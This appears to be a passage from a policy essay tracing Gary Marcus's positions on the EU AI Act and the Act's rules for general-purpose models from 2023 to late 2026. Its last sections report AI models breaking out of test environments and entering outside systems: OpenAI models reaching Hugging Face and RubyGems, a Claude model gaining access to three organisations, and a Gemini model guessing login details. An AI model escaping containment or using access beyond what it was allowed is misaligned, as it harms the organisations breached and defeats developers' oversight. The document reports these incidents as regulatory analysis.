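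The Act is much weaker than the list of measures Marcus called for in June 2023. He wanted an approval process before companies deploy AI at large scale. Under the Act, the provider of a GPT-4-class model must notify the Commission but does not need approval. He also wanted independent outsiders to audit AI after release. Article 55 lets providers do their own testing, although the AI Office can order an evaluation and appoint outside experts to carry it out. On copyright, he wanted developers to use only work whose owners had opted in, but the Act requires them to respect opt-outs instead. The Act has no liability rules. He got most of what he asked for only on labels, since providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect.

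### Too weak or too strict

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, welcomed the deal but thought its lower tier nearly useless. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) called the minimum standards "a tiger too toothless" because they covered little beyond transparency and copyright. He wanted to require cybersecurity, adversarial testing and safeguards against illegal output for all foundation models. He argued mainly that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should have the duty to prevent it, and that for a flaw in a model, including a smaller one, this is the developer. This was an economic version of the letters' point about a single point of failure.

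He also thought the threshold was ten times too high. At 10^24 FLOP, he wrote, the top tier would include GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which people were already using. It would also include the 70-billion-parameter model in the calculation above. Three days later, Hacker's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gave a new example, Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral had released just after the deal. This open model matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks although it was much smaller. Mixtral combines eight "expert" networks and uses only some of them for each token, so it needs less computing power than its total size suggests.

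Mixtral is good evidence that a fixed count of operations becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. It is weaker evidence that the top tier missed a model it should have covered, because that tier was meant for the most advanced models and Mixtral was competing with GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. Hacker's case therefore depends on whether models like GPT-3.5 were already dangerous. He pointed to malware and to biological and chemical terrorism. LeCun had written in November that there was "no clear evidence so far" of language models giving anyone harmful knowledge that wasn't already freely available. On the evidence of 2023, a lighter regime for such models was defensible, but only if the Commission was ready to use its power to designate models below the threshold.

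Hacker's remedy for open models was more drastic. He recommended banning the release of weights for quite capable models, those trained with around 10^23 FLOP or more, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The ban would have threatened Mistral's business and Meta's Llama models, and neither Marcus nor the letters had called for anything like it.

Industry groups made the opposite complaint. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, said negotiators had sacrificed "future-proof" legislation "for a quick deal" and predicted an "exodus" of European AI companies. *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) also quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, who thought lawmakers should have waited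 until they understood what they were regulating.

These objections were to the Act as a whole and did not apply well to its rules for foundation models. Most developers of such models faced only paperwork and copyright duties. Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society, made before anyone had to comply, that compliance would cost about 1% of total development costs even for models of around 10^24 FLOP. Investors were not leaving. Meyer's newsletter of 11 December also reported that Mistral had raised €385 million at a valuation of $2 billion, though its backers had probably decided to invest before the deal. Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which had opposed the compute threshold in October, now said that the provisions for smaller companies would strengthen European start-ups.

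### Did the letters make a difference?

The outcome is close to what Marcus and his fellow signatories had asked for, but most of it had been proposed before they wrote. The Parliament had wanted binding rules since June, and the Commission had suggested tiers in October. Spain's last draft went to governments on 28 November, the day the letter to Berlin came out, so the letter cannot have inspired it.

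The people who made the deal gave other reasons for it. Co-rapporteur Brando Benifei credited the Parliament's "resilience". In *The European AI Act is here!* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, described years of consultation and complained of companies that had "tried to discourage us". Neither man mentioned the letters. Germany did vote for the final text, but so did every other member state, including France, which had held out longest.

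The letters may still have helped. Public support from Hinton and Bengio could have made it easier for the Parliament to hold firm, or harder for Berlin to block the whole law over this one issue. Showing that would require evidence from inside the talks, such as a minister or official who recalled changing position because of a letter. In his December post, Marcus offered no such evidence and claimed no credit. His own influence is even harder to isolate because he was one of many signatories, and Hinton and Bengio, who also signed, had greater scientific standing.

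## Marcus's later views and the rules in force, 2024 to 2026

Marcus made his clearest comment on the adopted Act in September 2024, about six weeks after it entered into force. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that the EU "actually has some legislation" while American citizens were "sitting ducks". He mentioned the EU only briefly, as a contrast, to explain why Americans should put pressure on Congress, and said nothing about foundation models, tiers or the compute threshold. The remark shows that he preferred the Act to no law, but not what he thought of the rules he had campaigned for.

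The interview helped publicise Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published that month. Fortune ran part of it as Marcus (2024), *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*. The excerpt doesn't mention the Act, but it returns to some of the arguments of 2023. Marcus answers the claim that start-ups can't afford regulation by quoting his fellow signatory Stuart Russell, who said that sandwich shops face far more of it than AI companies do. He also complains that nobody can trace misinformation made with "deliberately unregulated open-source software". That complaint could apply to the Act's exemption for open models, but Marcus doesn't make the connection and may have had only American law in mind.

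The attorney Michael Rosen calls Marcus "a strong proponent" of the Act in *AI in the Crosshairs*, a hostile review of the book in the Washington Free Beacon. Rosen supports this with no quotation from Marcus about the Act, but he does quote Marcus's complaint that Silicon Valley wants "voluntary rather than mandatory commitments", which Marcus had also made in 2023.

Marcus may have made a fuller statement. Jarovsky, in *Taming Silicon Valley & Governing AI*, announced a live conversation with him that would cover the Act. Around Thanksgiving 2024, Marcus recommended a recent interview on "EU vs US AI policy", perhaps the same conversation. Neither notice includes his views.

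No statement by Marcus on the Act from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, though he writes several posts a week and may have made one. He published twelve posts between mid-October and mid-November 2026, including one about AI agents attacking American banks and one about Anthropic's draft share prospectus. None of their titles mentions the Act, although the Commission was questioning Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. Titles are weak evidence of what posts contain, and the lack of a mention is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

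### What he wants from regulators

Marcus has said much more about regulation in general. Chartable's *Gary Marcus' keynote at AGI-24* summarises a 2024 talk in which he called for transparency about training data, full disclosure of testing, independent audits, and national and global AI agencies. He told Hendrix that his book had about eleven proposals and that he wished one were enough.

Marcus wants a "manifest", his term for a list of what a model was trained on, so that artists and writers can be paid. The Act requires a public summary of the training data. The summary lists the main data collections and explains the other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* from the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. A novelist could learn from it that a developer had used a certain collection of books, but not necessarily that her own novel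 was among them. The summary therefore helps copyright holders know where to start asking, but it isn't enough to work out who should be paid and how much.

The Act comes less close to meeting Marcus's demand that companies disclose their tests. Providers of the most capable models must test them and document the results, but mostly for the AI Office rather than the public. Under the voluntary code of practice, they publish a summary only if a model may be riskier than comparable ones already on sale in the EU, and only as far as necessary. Marcus also wants companies to weigh benefits against risks before a wide release. The code asks them to decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria they set themselves in advance.

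The code comes closer than the Act to Marcus's wish for independent audits. Signatories agree to have outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. But in November 2026 three non-profits, joined by Russell and others, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

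Of his proposals, Marcus explained the dedicated agency to Hendrix at the greatest length. He argued that senators can't write a new law for every new model, just as they can't study the trial data each time a drug like Wegovy appears. The US has the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review drugs, and he said AI needs a body with similar expertise. He expected other countries to create one before the US did, but didn't name the EU's AI Office, which already existed. The AI Office has some of what he described, including technical staff and the power to inspect models. Unlike the FDA, it doesn't decide whether a product may go on sale.

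Some of his proposals are outside the scope of the Act's model rules. He wants governments to fund research into other kinds of AI and to reward socially useful products with tax incentives. DataEthics' *Gary Marcus Taming Silicon Valley* reports that the book also calls for a binding international treaty.

### A year of duties without fines

The Commission released the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Thirteen independent experts had drafted it with contributions from nearly a thousand companies, academics and other groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk.

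OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed the code. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, despite their lobbying in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. By January 2026, Meta and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had signed none of it. The Act still binds these companies, but their refusals support the doubts about voluntary codes raised in the 2023 letters, since a voluntary code alone would have missed some of the largest developers.

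The duties on models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. That year was something like the observation period that France, Germany and Italy had proposed, except that it had a fixed end date and the duties were already law. Compliance was patchy. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission had to chase providers who had not published summaries of their training data. Some of them may have been within their rights, because the Act gives models released before August 2025 two more years to comply. A more serious lapse came in May 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI, which had signed the code, failed to file the report that the Act required.

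Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, found the supervisors very cooperative before August but thinks they now expect companies to have their paperwork ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

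### Fewer than twenty companies?

The number of companies that received requests is also a rough check on the general letter's claim that a law aimed at high-impact models would bind fewer than 20 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them.

That doesn't refute the letter, because the requests went to providers in both tiers, and the number in the top tier could still be below 20. Mätzler notes that providers with systemic-risk models got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients when she spoke to the Brussels news site Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

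The lower tier is much larger. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reproduces the Commission's guideline that a general-purpose model is one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language. This is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model crosses it at about 1.1 billion parameters:

6 × (1.1 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 10^23 FLOP

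A model of that size is small enough that a firm doesn't have to be rich to train one. The letter's figure was therefore a fair guide to who would face the heavy duties, but not to how many companies the final Act would regulate. Marcus had asked for requirements on "at least" the most capable models, which allowed for a lower tier.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

Enforcement of the model rules began on time, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk applications, which were due on 2 August 2026. It did so through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) says the Act overregulates such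 systems and complains that the postponement only gives Brussels more time.

The omnibus did not postpone the European Commission's powers over models. The Commission's original proposal even expanded the AI Office's role by putting it in charge of overseeing systems built on general-purpose models.

This is close to the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy had proposed in 2023. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a model, while a company selling software that ranks job applicants has no high-risk duties until December 2027, because the EU delayed them. Those duties are the part of the Act that deals most directly with one of Marcus's complaints. He told Hendrix that companies were using AI to judge applicants and that no law let outsiders audit it for discrimination.

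### When test models reached real systems

Accidents at AI laboratories were the first serious test of the model rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details.

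These incidents count against the three governments' main argument in 2023, that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it and not in the technology, because no customer had applied the technology when they occurred. A developer's test is also a use, but rules written for banks, hospitals and employers would not have covered it, and only the developer could have prevented what happened. The letter to Berlin had made that point about developers, although its examples were harms that come after release.

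The incidents also fit poorly with some of Marcus's earlier statements. In 2023 he had been unsure whether runaway AI was a real danger, and a year later he told Hendrix that "Terminator-like scenarios" were "not our pressing concerns". A model that breaks into three companies is still very far from taking over the world. Marcus had always listed cybercrime among the dangers, but he had been thinking of criminals who misuse a model, and no criminal was involved in these incidents.

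His main remedy, approval before deployment, would not obviously have helped either, because the Google incident happened before deployment, during the kind of safety test that he wants companies to run. His comparison with medicine is more useful here than the proposal he drew from it, because the FDA also controls how companies may test new drugs on people. An equivalent rule for AI would set conditions for safety tests, such as cutting off the model's internet access.

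### Does the Act apply inside the laboratory?

The Commission thinks it already has such a rule. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. Several lawyers disagree. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing something on the market, and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model. The Act also exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion.

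The Commission's reading fits the duty to reduce risks better, because that duty would achieve little if it began only on the day of release. The lawyers' reading fits the wording better, at least for a model that a company never puts on the market. The Commission would more easily win a case about a model that was already on sale or that the company later released.

Even a win might not achieve much. The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut that model down and now uses another. He suggested making companies abide by the code, in which OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after a serious incident. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the Parliament, believes the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

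Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One of the topics was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Uuk, the Commission then asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

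On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would make the disputed exemption central to the case. As of 6 December the Commission had not opened proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).
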